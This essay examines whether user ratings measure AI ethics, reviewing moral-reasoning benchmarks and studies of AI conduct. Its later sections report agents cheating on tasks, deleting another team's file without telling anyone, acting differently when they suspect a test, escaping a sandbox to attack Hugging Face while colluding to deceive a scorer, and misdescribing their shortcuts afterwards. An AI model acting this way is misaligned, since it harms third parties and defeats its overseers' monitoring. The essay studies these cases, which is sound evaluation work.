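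*In Defense (Sort of) of Student Evaluations of Teaching* similarly argues that students are experts on what they experienced and ought to have a voice, though it accepts that they aren't qualified to say whether a lecturer chose the best readings. People who have to live with a chatbot's advice have a similar claim to be heard. If a benefits office replaced its staff with a chatbot and refused to hear complaints because an expert panel had approved it, the office would be treating claimants badly even if the panel was right. But as with public votes on self-driving cars, users can be entitled to a say and still be wrong.

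Ratings are also cheap and quick to collect. A developer can learn within hours that a new version is irritating people, whereas a careful audit might take months. Benton and Li describe a course in which students gave feedback four times during the semester. After the first three rounds, the instructor discussed the results with the class and made three changes that the students had voted for, and the final ratings were higher than any earlier ones. The changes may have improved the teaching, or the students may have liked being consulted, and either would be a reason to ask for their feedback.

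Approval ratings are good evidence on narrower questions, such as whether users felt respected, whether they found the system's explanations clear, and whether they accept it in a particular role, like taking a patient's history before an appointment. However, someone can find an explanation clear and still misunderstand it. To check understanding, a researcher would ask users to repeat the advice in their own words.

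How much a high rating should change our minds depends partly on how the question was worded. Berk advises universities to ask students only about behaviour they have seen or experienced during the course. For a chatbot, "Did it pressure you to buy anything?" is a much better question than "Does it have integrity?", because the user was there and knows the answer.

*An overview of research on student surveys*, from the University of Kansas, finds that researchers disagree about whether student ratings are valid but agree that ratings should be only one measure of teaching. A similar policy for chatbots would keep user ratings but stop using them for questions that users can't answer.

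### Informed and delayed ratings

Ratings become stronger evidence when users know more. For the travel assistant that secretly favours hotels that pay its developer, researchers could show users the commission and the cheaper hotel it left out before asking for a rating. If 80% of honest assistants and 20% of dishonest ones got high ratings from informed users (again, invented figures), the likelihood ratio would be 4, and a high rating would raise our belief that an assistant is honest from 0.5 to 0.8.

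But somebody has to discover the commission before users can take it into account, and that discovery is better evidence of dishonesty than any rating. Informed ratings can then show how much users mind. They might not care about a small commission that had worried the developer, or they might be furious about something the developer had thought trivial.

Delayed ratings give users time to find things out for themselves. Someone who used a chatbot's letter to dispute a bill can judge its advice better after the company has replied. But waiting doesn't help if users learn nothing new. Berk reports correlations of 0.54 to 0.80 between current students' ratings and alumni ratings, so graduates seem to keep much the same opinion of their teachers. A second rating a month later from the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs would help only if they had discovered the mistake by then.

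Opinions of medical care are less settled. Xu and colleagues found that more than half of patients had moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale within a year, so a single survey is a poor guide to what patients think of their care over the long term. A developer could ask the same users for a rating straight after a conversation and again a month later, then ask those whose answers had changed what they had learned in between.

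## What can tests of moral reasoning show that ratings cannot?

People who want advice usually ask about one problem once, so even well-informed users rate only the answers they get. Researchers who test moral reasoning choose the questions, so they can give a model several versions of the same case and see which details change its verdict.

### The *Nature* roadmap

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in February 2026 by Julia Haas and colleagues, sets out the plan for testing competence that Joshua May worked on. Freire and colleagues explain that the plan starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what speakers know about their language, and performance, how they use it on a given occasion. For example, a tourist can read a perfect sentence from a phrasebook without knowing the language.

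A model's good moral answer may only reproduce patterns in its training data, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. According to the UAB Reporter, models have in effect memorised the internet, including moral questions that experts wrote for people and published discussions of the answers. Haas and colleagues therefore want to test models on questions they haven't seen, such as an unusual case of artificial insemination that complicates a family's relationships.

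They call for adversarial tests, which try to expose a model that is only matching patterns, and confirmatory tests, which look for evidence that the right considerations shape its answers. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains that this is necessary because nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning given in it.

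Small changes in how a question is asked can also change a model's answer. In one case that Haas and colleagues cite, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. A user who asks only once would not see this inconsistency.

Two further difficulties come from morality itself. The first, which Haas and colleagues call "moral multidimensionality", is that a verdict can depend on many interacting considerations, mixed in with others that don't matter. The second, moral pluralism, is that norms differ between cultures and between areas of life. Haas and colleagues don't think a clever question can solve the second difficulty, and suggest an international effort to write tests for particular cultures.

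### Changing one detail

An example in the UAB Reporter illustrates the roadmap's approach. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and it doesn't matter whether one lies on a Monday or a Tuesday.

Suppose a woman falsely tells her husband that she has to work late, and a researcher asks whether the lie is wrong. The table extends this example and compares a reasonable verdict with the verdicts of two crude, invented models. One model labels every lie wrong, and the other labels any lie acceptable if it involves a surprise party.

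| Why she lies | Reasonable verdict | Condemns every lie | Excuses any surprise party |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is having an affair | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| She is planning his surprise party | Fine | Wrong | Fine |
| The same party, on a Tuesday instead of a Monday | Fine | Wrong | Fine |
| The same party, but he will cancel a hospital appointment to mind the children | Wrong | Wrong | Fine |

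A user who asked only about the affair would be happy with either model. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the day, would not reveal either model's fault, because a model that always gives the same answer passes that test. The researcher also has to change more than one relevant detail, because the second model goes wrong only in the last row.

The researcher compares the model's verdicts with one another and ignores how pleasant they are to read, so a charming manner doesn't help. But someone still has to decide which details matter. Nearly everyone will agree that it doesn't matter whether something happens on a Tuesday, but they may disagree about whether it matters that a husband once mentioned he dislikes surprises.

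### Ready-made cases and new ones

Most tests of moral reasoning have been much simpler than this. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models' moral abilities. In all but one, the models had to give verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference, such as the judgements of crowd workers or experts. When the reference is the judgements of a crowd, a high score shows that the model agrees with the crowd, as it did for Delphi.

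Only 33 of the papers asked models for reasons, and 27 assessed how good the reasoning was. None checked whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that produced its verdict.

Snoswell and colleagues mainly object that the test cases come with the relevant facts already picked out. When a researcher writes two sentences about a man who steals medicine for his dying wife, every detail is there because it matters. They say the researcher has then done 99% of the work for the model. The figure is rhetorical, but the point is fair. Only three papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

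*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of case. In the first experiment, six models and a group of lay people answered questions about 12 published cases. They had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgement and say what further information would help. The researchers kept the best lay answer to each case. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs, judging each step separately.

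Four of the six models were better than the lay answers at picking out relevant features, and none was significantly worse on any step.

The second experiment used 12 new cases, adapted from unpublished stories, in which the important facts were buried among trivial ones. This time three of the six models were significantly worse than lay people at picking out what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list of features would beat a lay person's an estimated 53% of the time on the published cases but only 41% on the new ones. The models still gave reasons and drew conclusions about as well as people did, so they mostly had trouble noticing the important facts. Someone who rates a polished explanation may not check whether it left any of those facts out.

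The new cases were both unfamiliar and cluttered, so the experiment can't show whether the models had relied on memory in the first round or were distracted in the second. It also shares an important weakness with approval ratings, because lay people voted on which answer was better. Professional philosophers answered the new cases too, and the voters didn't prefer their answers to those of lay people on any step. Philosophers may be no better at answering these cases, or the voters may have been unable to recognise a better answer.

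In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models without using voters. They gave the models 1,000 short cases, then the same cases with distractions added: an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat history. Software compared the meaning of the features each model listed with and without the distractions. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed much the same. This result is more encouraging than the one from 2025.

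It is still only half of the surprise-party test, because a model that overlooked the same feature both times would pass. The researchers rely on earlier studies to show that models find the right features in the undistracted cases. These include studies in which Aharoni and colleagues and Dillion and colleagues asked people to rate moral explanations, so part of the argument still rests on approval ratings.

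### Marking the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) tests models' reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas against criteria that experts wrote in advance for what good reasoning should contain. In some dilemmas, a person wants advice, for example on whether to force down an unappetising meal that a friend has cooked. In others, the model has to act, for example as a research system that could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed each set.

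Each criterion has a weight from −3 for something very damaging to +3 for something essential. Suppose the meal had just four criteria: noticing the friend's effort (+3), considering whether a white lie would harm the friendship (+2), suggesting a tactful way out (+1) and telling the guest to insult the cook (−3). A response that doesn't consider the white lie but meets the other two positive criteria and avoids the insult gets 7 of the 9 points, or 78%.

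People tend to give high marks to advice they agree with, but the rubrics seem to avoid this. For 30 of the dilemmas, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The first models tested satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about logically weighing considerations against each other. Their scores also had no clear relationship with their standing on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies. If this result holds up, a model's popularity is weak evidence of how well it reasons through a dilemma. But the comparison covered only about 14 models, so it could have missed a moderate correlation. It also used scores for the models' intermediate "thinking" text, while the voters judged their replies.

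Length can distort these scores too, because longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion. In several model families, a smaller, wordier model outscored the largest one. *MoReBench* therefore also reports a score that corrects for length.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, June 2026) gives scores for newer models. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the criteria broke the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should fit most good responses and not just one line of argument. Some criteria combined several demands, such as requiring a response to be both "suitable and humane" to get the mark. The table shows some of the scores, out of 100, before and after they had these criteria rewritten.

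| Model | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B (a small model) | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than the original scores suggested. They may be right, but GPT-5.4 proposed the rewritten scoring criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro approved them, and both were among the models being scored. With the new criteria, a model small enough to run on a laptop scores within about a point of Claude Opus 4.6. Either basic moral analysis is easy for language models, or the new criteria are too lenient to distinguish good reasoning from mediocre reasoning. Human scores on the same task would help, but Zhu and Lazar point out that there are none.

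### Do models rank moral values consistently?

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test models without deciding which answers are good. If a model judges wounding someone worse than betraying a friend, and betraying a friend worse than defiling a shrine, it should also judge wounding someone worse than defiling a shrine. This property is called transitivity. If the model instead judges defiling the shrine worse than wounding someone, its three choices form a cycle and can't all come from a single ranking of wrongs.

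The researchers asked five models which of two wrongful acts was worse, each described in one sentence. The acts came from seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness, disloyalty and sacrilege. Pairing the seven kinds gave 21 comparisons, which each model made at six levels of severity and in both orders. This produced 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking. That is far more than chance would produce, since tossing a coin for each of the 21 pairs would give a consistent ranking only about once in 416 tries. The other 24 sets each contained at least one circle. When the researchers required a model to favour the worse act with at least 90% probability in every pair, only 8 sets passed, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

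Reversing the order of the two acts changed the model's ranking, or the way it failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and second from last in the other.

When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models seemed to have a stable ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the mildest. Averaging can create a ranking that was never there. Take three acts, A, B and C, and these invented probabilities:

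| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Second set | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Both sets form cycles, in opposite directions, but averaging them produces a consistent ranking of A, B, C. Average approval ratings could similarly mislead by suggesting that a chatbot has a settled moral character when its behavior varies from one conversation to the next.

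The result of this test doesn't depend on anyone's taste. But a model that ranked wrongs alphabetically would pass it, so Wasson and colleagues present transitivity as necessary for weighing values but not sufficient. They also had to turn off the models' step-by-step reasoning to read the probabilities of their answers, and models that can reason first may do better. The order of moral questions affects people's answers too.

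### Why a rubric is easier to check than a rating

The experts who wrote the *MoReBench* criteria were also giving their opinions. More than half were American and about three quarters were men, and they may share blind spots, as users do. So it is reasonable to ask why their judgement should count for more than a user's thumbs-up.

One reason is that the experts wrote down what they were looking for before they saw any model's answer, so a warm or fluent reply couldn't persuade them to change the standard. A user who rates a chatbot 6 out of 7 for integrity may decide what integrity means only after enjoying the conversation.

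Separate criteria also give people specific things to check. When two experts independently decided whether responses met each criterion, their agreement was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They might have agreed much less about how "moral" the responses were overall. An automated judge does the routine marking, and its errors can be measured because the experts marked a sample of the same responses. It makes mistakes fairly often, with an accuracy score of about 76 out of 100 where it did worst.

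Zhu and Lazar's criticism illustrates this advantage of tests over ratings. They could go through more than 11,000 criteria, say which ones were unfair, and measure how changing them affected the scores. Nobody can examine a user's rating of 6 out of 7 this way, because the user hasn't given the reasons for it.

Stated criteria aren't necessarily good, and a model can satisfy them superficially. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that mentioning a consideration is different from using it. A response can earn marks for listing a patient's wishes, the family's feelings and the cost, even if its recommendation is unrelated to all three.

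### Do moral benchmarks measure ethics?

Some philosophers doubt that these benchmarks measure ethics at all. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, 2024) examines ETHICS, a widely cited dataset meant to test models on several moral theories. Its questions about utilitarianism ask which of two situations is more pleasant, but many utilitarians think that more than pleasure matters. Its questions about deontology, or theories centred on duties, test whether a model can follow rules, which a utilitarian who believes in useful rules could do equally well.

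Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, both trained as academic philosophers, also relabelled 100 items from each of three categories. They disagreed with the official answer to 19% of the utilitarianism items, and found that 18% of the deontology items could be answered just by knowing what is physically impossible. A model could therefore do well on some items without any moral understanding and lose marks on others despite having good judgement.

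They think questionnaires that psychologists have validated across cultures are a more promising starting point than moral theories. Kierans and colleagues disagree, because such questionnaires show what a model treats as important but not what it concludes from that. A utilitarian and a Kantian may both care a great deal about harm and still disagree about whether to harm one person to save five. Kierans and colleagues seem right, because only a model's answer to a specific case would show what it concludes. They also found no existing benchmark that covers everything a test of moral reasoning needs.

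A more practical worry is that models may have memorised the test cases. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed, 66 used fixed sets of cases, and once a set is public, newer models may have trained on it. *MoReBench* plans to keep half of its dilemmas private, which is a good precaution, but many of the dilemmas came from collections that were already public, so models may have trained on similar ones.

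Moral theories also differ on the right answers. Snoswell and colleagues suggest asking whether a model is reasonable instead of looking for one correct verdict on hard cases. A reasonable model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it has adequate reasons for them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. Somebody still has to set the acceptable range, but that is easier than choosing one right answer, and the range would still rule out a model that approved of robbing a stranger at gunpoint. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) goes further and proposes testing the structure of a model's judgements before deciding which values it should have.

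*MoReBench* deals with the disagreement by testing models on five moral theories separately, using 150 extra examples. The models averaged about 65% when reasoning as Kantians or utilitarians, and 57% to 58% as virtue ethicists or as contractarians, who base morality on agreements that self-interested people would make. These scores measure how well a model can argue from an assigned theory, which a good debater can do even for a theory he thinks is false.

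### Reasoning well and acting well

According to the UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues think moral competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will behave well at scale. This makes sense if the model has to deal with situations nobody foresaw. For example, a system that helps allocate organs for transplant will be used for patients unlike any in its training data, and memorised answers won't help much with them.

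Moral reasoning doesn't always control behaviour. Snoswell and colleagues say that language models understand morality far better than they act on it. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin cite a review of more than 1,200 psychology papers that found researchers had been much more successful at studying how people think about morality than how they behave.

In *MoReBench*, the scores for models' thinking were only loosely related even to the scores for their final answers. The correlation was 0.47 with a correction for length and 0.21 without it, and neither was statistically significant. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* argues that methods for looking inside a model can't yet confirm that a verdict rests on the morally relevant considerations either.

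The chatbot that leaves brake faults out of the car dealer's adverts might pass all of these tests, and a researcher would have to read the adverts to notice the omissions.

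## What evidence of an AI's conduct would be convincing?

A model's stated values are weak evidence of how it behaves. People often fall short of the values they profess, and researchers have found similar gaps in language models. Judging a model's conduct requires looking at what it does in staged tasks and in real use, and at what happens to the people affected.

### From professed values to actions

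*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) compared the general values of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 with their verdicts on particular acts. The models rated how much considerations such as unfairness matter to right and wrong in one questionnaire, and judged 68 specific wrongs, such as an athlete taking a shortcut to win a marathon, in another. A model that rates fairness as very important should judge the athlete harshly.

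Each model answered both questionnaires many times, and Nunes and colleagues treated each run as a separate person. Within each questionnaire, the models were generally about as consistent as people. But their general values usually explained less than 8% of the variation in their verdicts on specific acts, compared with 17% to 38% in an earlier study of people. Nunes and colleagues concluded that the models had behaved hypocritically.

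This may be too harsh. People differ in how much they care about fairness, and the earlier study found that those who cared more judged unfair acts more severely, but runs of the same model may hardly differ in their values. If a model always said fairness was vital and always condemned the athlete, its answers would not vary, so it would score zero even though its judgments matched its stated values.

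*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between declared values and choices in people as well as models. The study compared the values that ten newer models endorsed on a questionnaire with the options they picked in 3,000 dilemmas taken from Reddit. The average correlation was only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people. The models made almost identical choices, so their results are closer to one observation than to ten. Each correlation also covers just ten values, so a figure of 0.32 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. The study therefore gives little reason to think that the gap is larger in models than in people.

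Picking an option in a questionnaire isn't an act, though. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) comes a little closer to testing conduct by asking a model both "Is it right to report?" and "Do you report?", but the second answer is only a statement of intent. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) first asks a model to judge a situation as an observer, then puts it in a matching situation as the agent and logs what it does, which reveals any gap between its judgement and its actions. According to the paper's subtitle, post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text, determines whether the model acts on its own judgement.

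*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on models that act as agents, concludes that the gap between how models do on tests of moral judgement and how they act widens sharply when they work autonomously. Models that do well on these tests can still act destructively when their goals conflict or someone puts them under social pressure.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites psychological research in which people's answers to hypothetical moral problems differed more from their behaviour when the problems gave less context. A bare question such as "Would you disclose a fault?" should therefore be a particularly poor guide to what someone does when a buyer is waiting and they have a bill to pay. The paper argues against assuming, without substantial evidence, that AI systems are free of this problem.

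### Staged tasks where cheating pays

Researchers can give a model a job in which misconduct would help it succeed, then see what it does. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a test of this kind for "reward hacking", which means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, in which each variant runs five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report it. A user who had asked for more space would have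 got it, and might well have given the agent the highest rating.

The table shows some of the rates, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences in the table mean little. But a model that cheats in more than half its runs clearly behaves differently from one that hardly ever does.

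An average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A rate of 0.8% could mean that a model cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Anyone planning to use the model for work like that scenario would need to know this. Gray Swan also publishes the results for each environment, which matter more than the ranking for this reason.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. These sales are a reason for other organisations to repeat the tests, but they don't justify dismissing differences as large as these.

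### Catching the cheating

A staged task gives good evidence only if researchers notice the misconduct. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (Yang, 2026) describes a test of how well models can find cheating in the logs of AI research agents. A typical log was over a million characters long and contained one cheating command among hundreds of legitimate ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheating and false alarms. Most of the others scored below 53. A user who sees only the finished work is even less likely to notice cheating.

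UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, checked its automated monitor against examples of cheating that people had found. Because the monitor can still miss cases, the institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm every successful case of cheating it counted. This removes false alarms but doesn't find missed cases, and NIST warns that its figures describe what its tool detected rather than how any model behaves in absolute terms.

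Another solution is to make the cheating easy to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into programming tasks so that software can tell automatically when an agent uses one. This avoids relying on a human reader or a second model, both of which can be unreliable. But the software only detects the planted shortcuts, and an agent may find others.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* separates recording what an AI did from judging whether it was right. In one of its scenarios, an engineer at a chemical spill asks an AI agent to enter an emergency code, but the agent's instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. Software records whether the agent enters the code, so people can agree on what it did even if they disagree about what it should have done.

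Asking a model about its conduct afterwards is not a reliable check. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in UK AISI's cybersecurity tests took prohibited shortcuts. When the institute asked about the shortcuts, the models' answers described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

### Is cheating on a task unethical?

An AI that cheats on a programming task can be acting unethically. Deleting another team's file harms somebody, and reporting success on work it hasn't done is deception. Some cheating is trivial, though, and some may come from misunderstanding the instructions.

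There is also some evidence that cheating can spread to other behaviour. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers trained a model on many tasks it could cheat on, to see what might happen if a developer made no serious effort to prevent cheating. The model learned to cheat, and according to Faisal, this developed into more serious misconduct. So developers have good reason to worry about petty cheating in training, but this doesn't show that a model which cheats in 8% of Gray Swan's runs will also mislead a customer.

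Gray Swan's other tests suggest that one kind of behaviour may be a poor guide to the rest. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, although they had cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. Resisting an attack is partly a matter of security rather than ethics, but the result still shows that a model can be safe in one respect and not in another. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6% for cheating, 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for "dark patterns", or manipulative design. Averaging these into a single ethics score would hide differences that a buyer needs to know.

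### When a model suspects a test

People behave better when they think someone is watching, and a model that recognises a test may also behave differently from usual. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than the company's other recent models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Suppose a model cheats in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of staged runs, researchers will see cheating in 2.9% of them (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%). If it suspects a test in only 10% of its real jobs, it will cheat in 18.1% of those, about six times the rate in the staged runs.

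A model that suspects it is being tested may behave no differently, or it might cheat more freely because it thinks nobody would get hurt. Researchers can compare runs where the model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't. The comparison is imperfect, because a model may suspect a test without saying so, and the scenarios that arouse suspicion may also be the ones where cheating is most tempting.

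When a model suspects it is being tested, a low cheating rate is weaker evidence than a high one. If the model behaves well and says it thinks this is a test, we can infer little about what it does at other times. If it cheats despite suspecting that researchers are watching, the researchers at least learn that observation doesn't prevent it from cheating.

More realistic tests would help, such as ones that copy the files, messages and interruptions of real jobs. The best check is to compare a model's test results with its behavior in real use.

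### Records of real use

Developers have large records of what their models have done for real users. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Anthropic researchers used an automated system to study 700,000 anonymised conversations with Claude. They selected about 308,000 in which Claude had to do more than supply facts, and identified the values its replies expressed. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28% of these conversations and strongly resisted them in 3%.

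These figures come from replies to people with real problems rather than from a questionnaire, but they don't show whether Claude was right to support or resist anyone. Strong support could be deserved encouragement or flattery. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to judge each case, as Sharma and colleagues tried to do when they searched rated conversations for signs of harm. A conversation also shows only what the model wrote. If Claude says it values honesty while drafting a car advert, someone still has to check whether the advert is true of the car.

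Real records are especially useful for detecting rare misconduct. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 10,000, a researcher who checks 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than one in 10,000, the researcher would need to check about 30,000 conversations and find no dangerous advice. A developer with millions of conversations can do this if its automated checker is accurate enough.

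Outsiders rarely have access to these logs, so they rely on reports. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 incidents that users described publicly. About 43% involved an agent doing more than anyone had asked, and 17% involved destructive actions such as deleting things. An automated classifier rated 121 incidents as severe, meaning the harm was critical or couldn't be undone.

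Nobody has verified these reports, and most came from places where programmers gather, so they are weak evidence about chatbots that give advice on debt or divorce. We also can't calculate a rate of misconduct from them, because we don't know how many jobs the agents did without incident. The 121 severe cases might have come from a hundred thousand jobs or a billion. Once someone has checked the individual reports, the collection can establish that certain kinds of misconduct happen outside the laboratory.

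Users can report only what they notice. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue drawn partly from tests, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. A high satisfaction score from any of those users would not have shown that the agent was honest.

None of the agents in the catalogue managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is encouraging, but an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue.

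### What happens to people

Outcomes show whether an AI left people better or worse off, including people who never used it, which a record of its conduct may not show. The experiments on sycophancy measured an outcome by counting how many people apologised after talking to a chatbot.

Third parties sometimes discover harm before the developer discloses it. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. User ratings of those agents would not have recorded the attack.

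A dramatic incident proves that something went wrong but doesn't show how often it happens. Researchers need a comparison to learn that. To find out whether the chatbot that writes adverts for car dealers harms buyers, a developer could randomly assign half of a group of dealers to use it and let the rest write their own. A mechanic would then inspect a sample of the cars each group sold and count the faults the adverts left out.

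Such trials have to be large. Suppose 2% of buyers get a car with an undisclosed serious fault when the dealers write the adverts, and 3% do when the chatbot writes them. The trial needs about 3,800 buyers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and more if buyers from the same dealer tend to have similar outcomes. The developer may have replaced the model by the time the trial ends.

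Outcomes also depend on luck and on other people. If the chatbot leaves out a fault but the buyer's brother, a mechanic, spots it, nobody gets hurt, but the chatbot still did something wrong. If an honest advert leads to a sale and the brakes fail for a reason nobody could have known, the chatbot isn't to blame. A dealer might also delete the chatbot's warning before publishing the advert. To know who was responsible, researchers need a record of what the chatbot did as well as the outcome.

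### A study that could validate the ratings

Approval ratings may still predict an AI's conduct, and a company that wanted to use them as evidence of ethics could test whether they do.

Convincing evidence should start from a claim that could turn out to be false. "Our integrity score measures ethics" is too vague to test, but "Chatbots with higher integrity scores mislead people outside the conversation less often" is specific enough, and it concerns something the raters can't see for themselves.

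Before collecting any data, researchers should publish their criteria for misconduct, their planned analysis and the result that would count against the claim. The criteria should cover what counts as misleading someone, for example leaving a known brake fault out of an advert or threatening a tenant with an illegal eviction. If researchers set the criteria afterwards, they could try ten definitions of misconduct and report the one that best matched the ratings.

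The situations should come from real use, with rare but serious ones included on purpose. If medical emergencies make up one conversation in 1,000, a random sample of 500 would probably contain none. Researchers could instead stage 500 emergencies to see how a chatbot handles them. If it gave dangerous advice in 10% of them, the researchers should weight that result by how often emergencies occur, which would add one dangerous reply per 10,000 conversations to the chatbot's overall rate.

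The people who score the chatbots' conduct shouldn't know how users rated each chatbot or which company made it. They could check each advert against a list of the car's actual faults, so that charm has little influence on the score. Two people should score a sample independently to show how far they agree. A separate group of users would rate the chatbots after ordinary conversations, without seeing the conduct scores.

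Discriminant evidence also requires the researchers to measure other qualities that could explain a high rating, such as fluency and agreement with the user. They could score each chatbot's fluency with software and use Naveed and Fain's two-sided test of disputes to measure agreement. Agreement can be hard to separate from ethical conduct because unwarranted agreement is itself a kind of misconduct. But the claim in this study concerns people outside the conversation, so the researchers can treat agreement with the user as a separate quality.

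Finally, they would test whether the ratings predict conduct among chatbots that are equally fluent and agreeable. For a single rival, the formula is:

partial correlation = (*r*<sub>RC</sub> − *r*<sub>RF</sub> × *r*<sub>CF</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>RF</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>CF</sub>²))

Suppose that ratings have a correlation of 0.50 with good conduct and 0.70 with fluency, and that conduct and fluency have a correlation of 0.60. The partial correlation between ratings and conduct, controlling for fluency, is (0.50 − 0.42) / √(0.51 × 0.64), or 0.14. Fluency therefore accounts for most of the apparent link between ratings and conduct. If the partial correlation had stayed near 0.50, the ratings would be much stronger evidence of good conduct.

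A poor measure of fluency would make this test too easy, because fluency would still affect the result. The company would also have to repeat the study if it began training its chatbot to raise the score.

### Why 20 models are too few

Gray Swan's test of cheating covers 20 models, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the two measures were unrelated, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur in fewer than 5% of studies. When the researchers hold fluency and agreement fixed, the threshold rises to about 0.47.

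A study of 20 models could easily miss a real but modest correlation between user ratings and ethical conduct. If the true correlation were 0.3, the study would find a statistically significant result only about a quarter of the time. A nonsignificant result therefore wouldn't show that the ratings are useless. An observed correlation of 0.3, for instance, would be compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.16 to 0.66.

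Significant results would be misleading too. In a study of this size, a positive correlation must be at least 0.44 to be significant, so if the true correlation is 0.3, every significant positive result will overstate it by nearly half or more. Researchers would need about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3.

Even 20 models may not count as 20 independent cases, because several can come from the same company. The seven that cheated least in Gray Swan's test all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. If users also preferred those companies' models, ratings and conduct would correlate across the whole list, but the correlation might reflect only a difference between those two companies and the rest. The models that users liked better within each company might be no more honest than the others.

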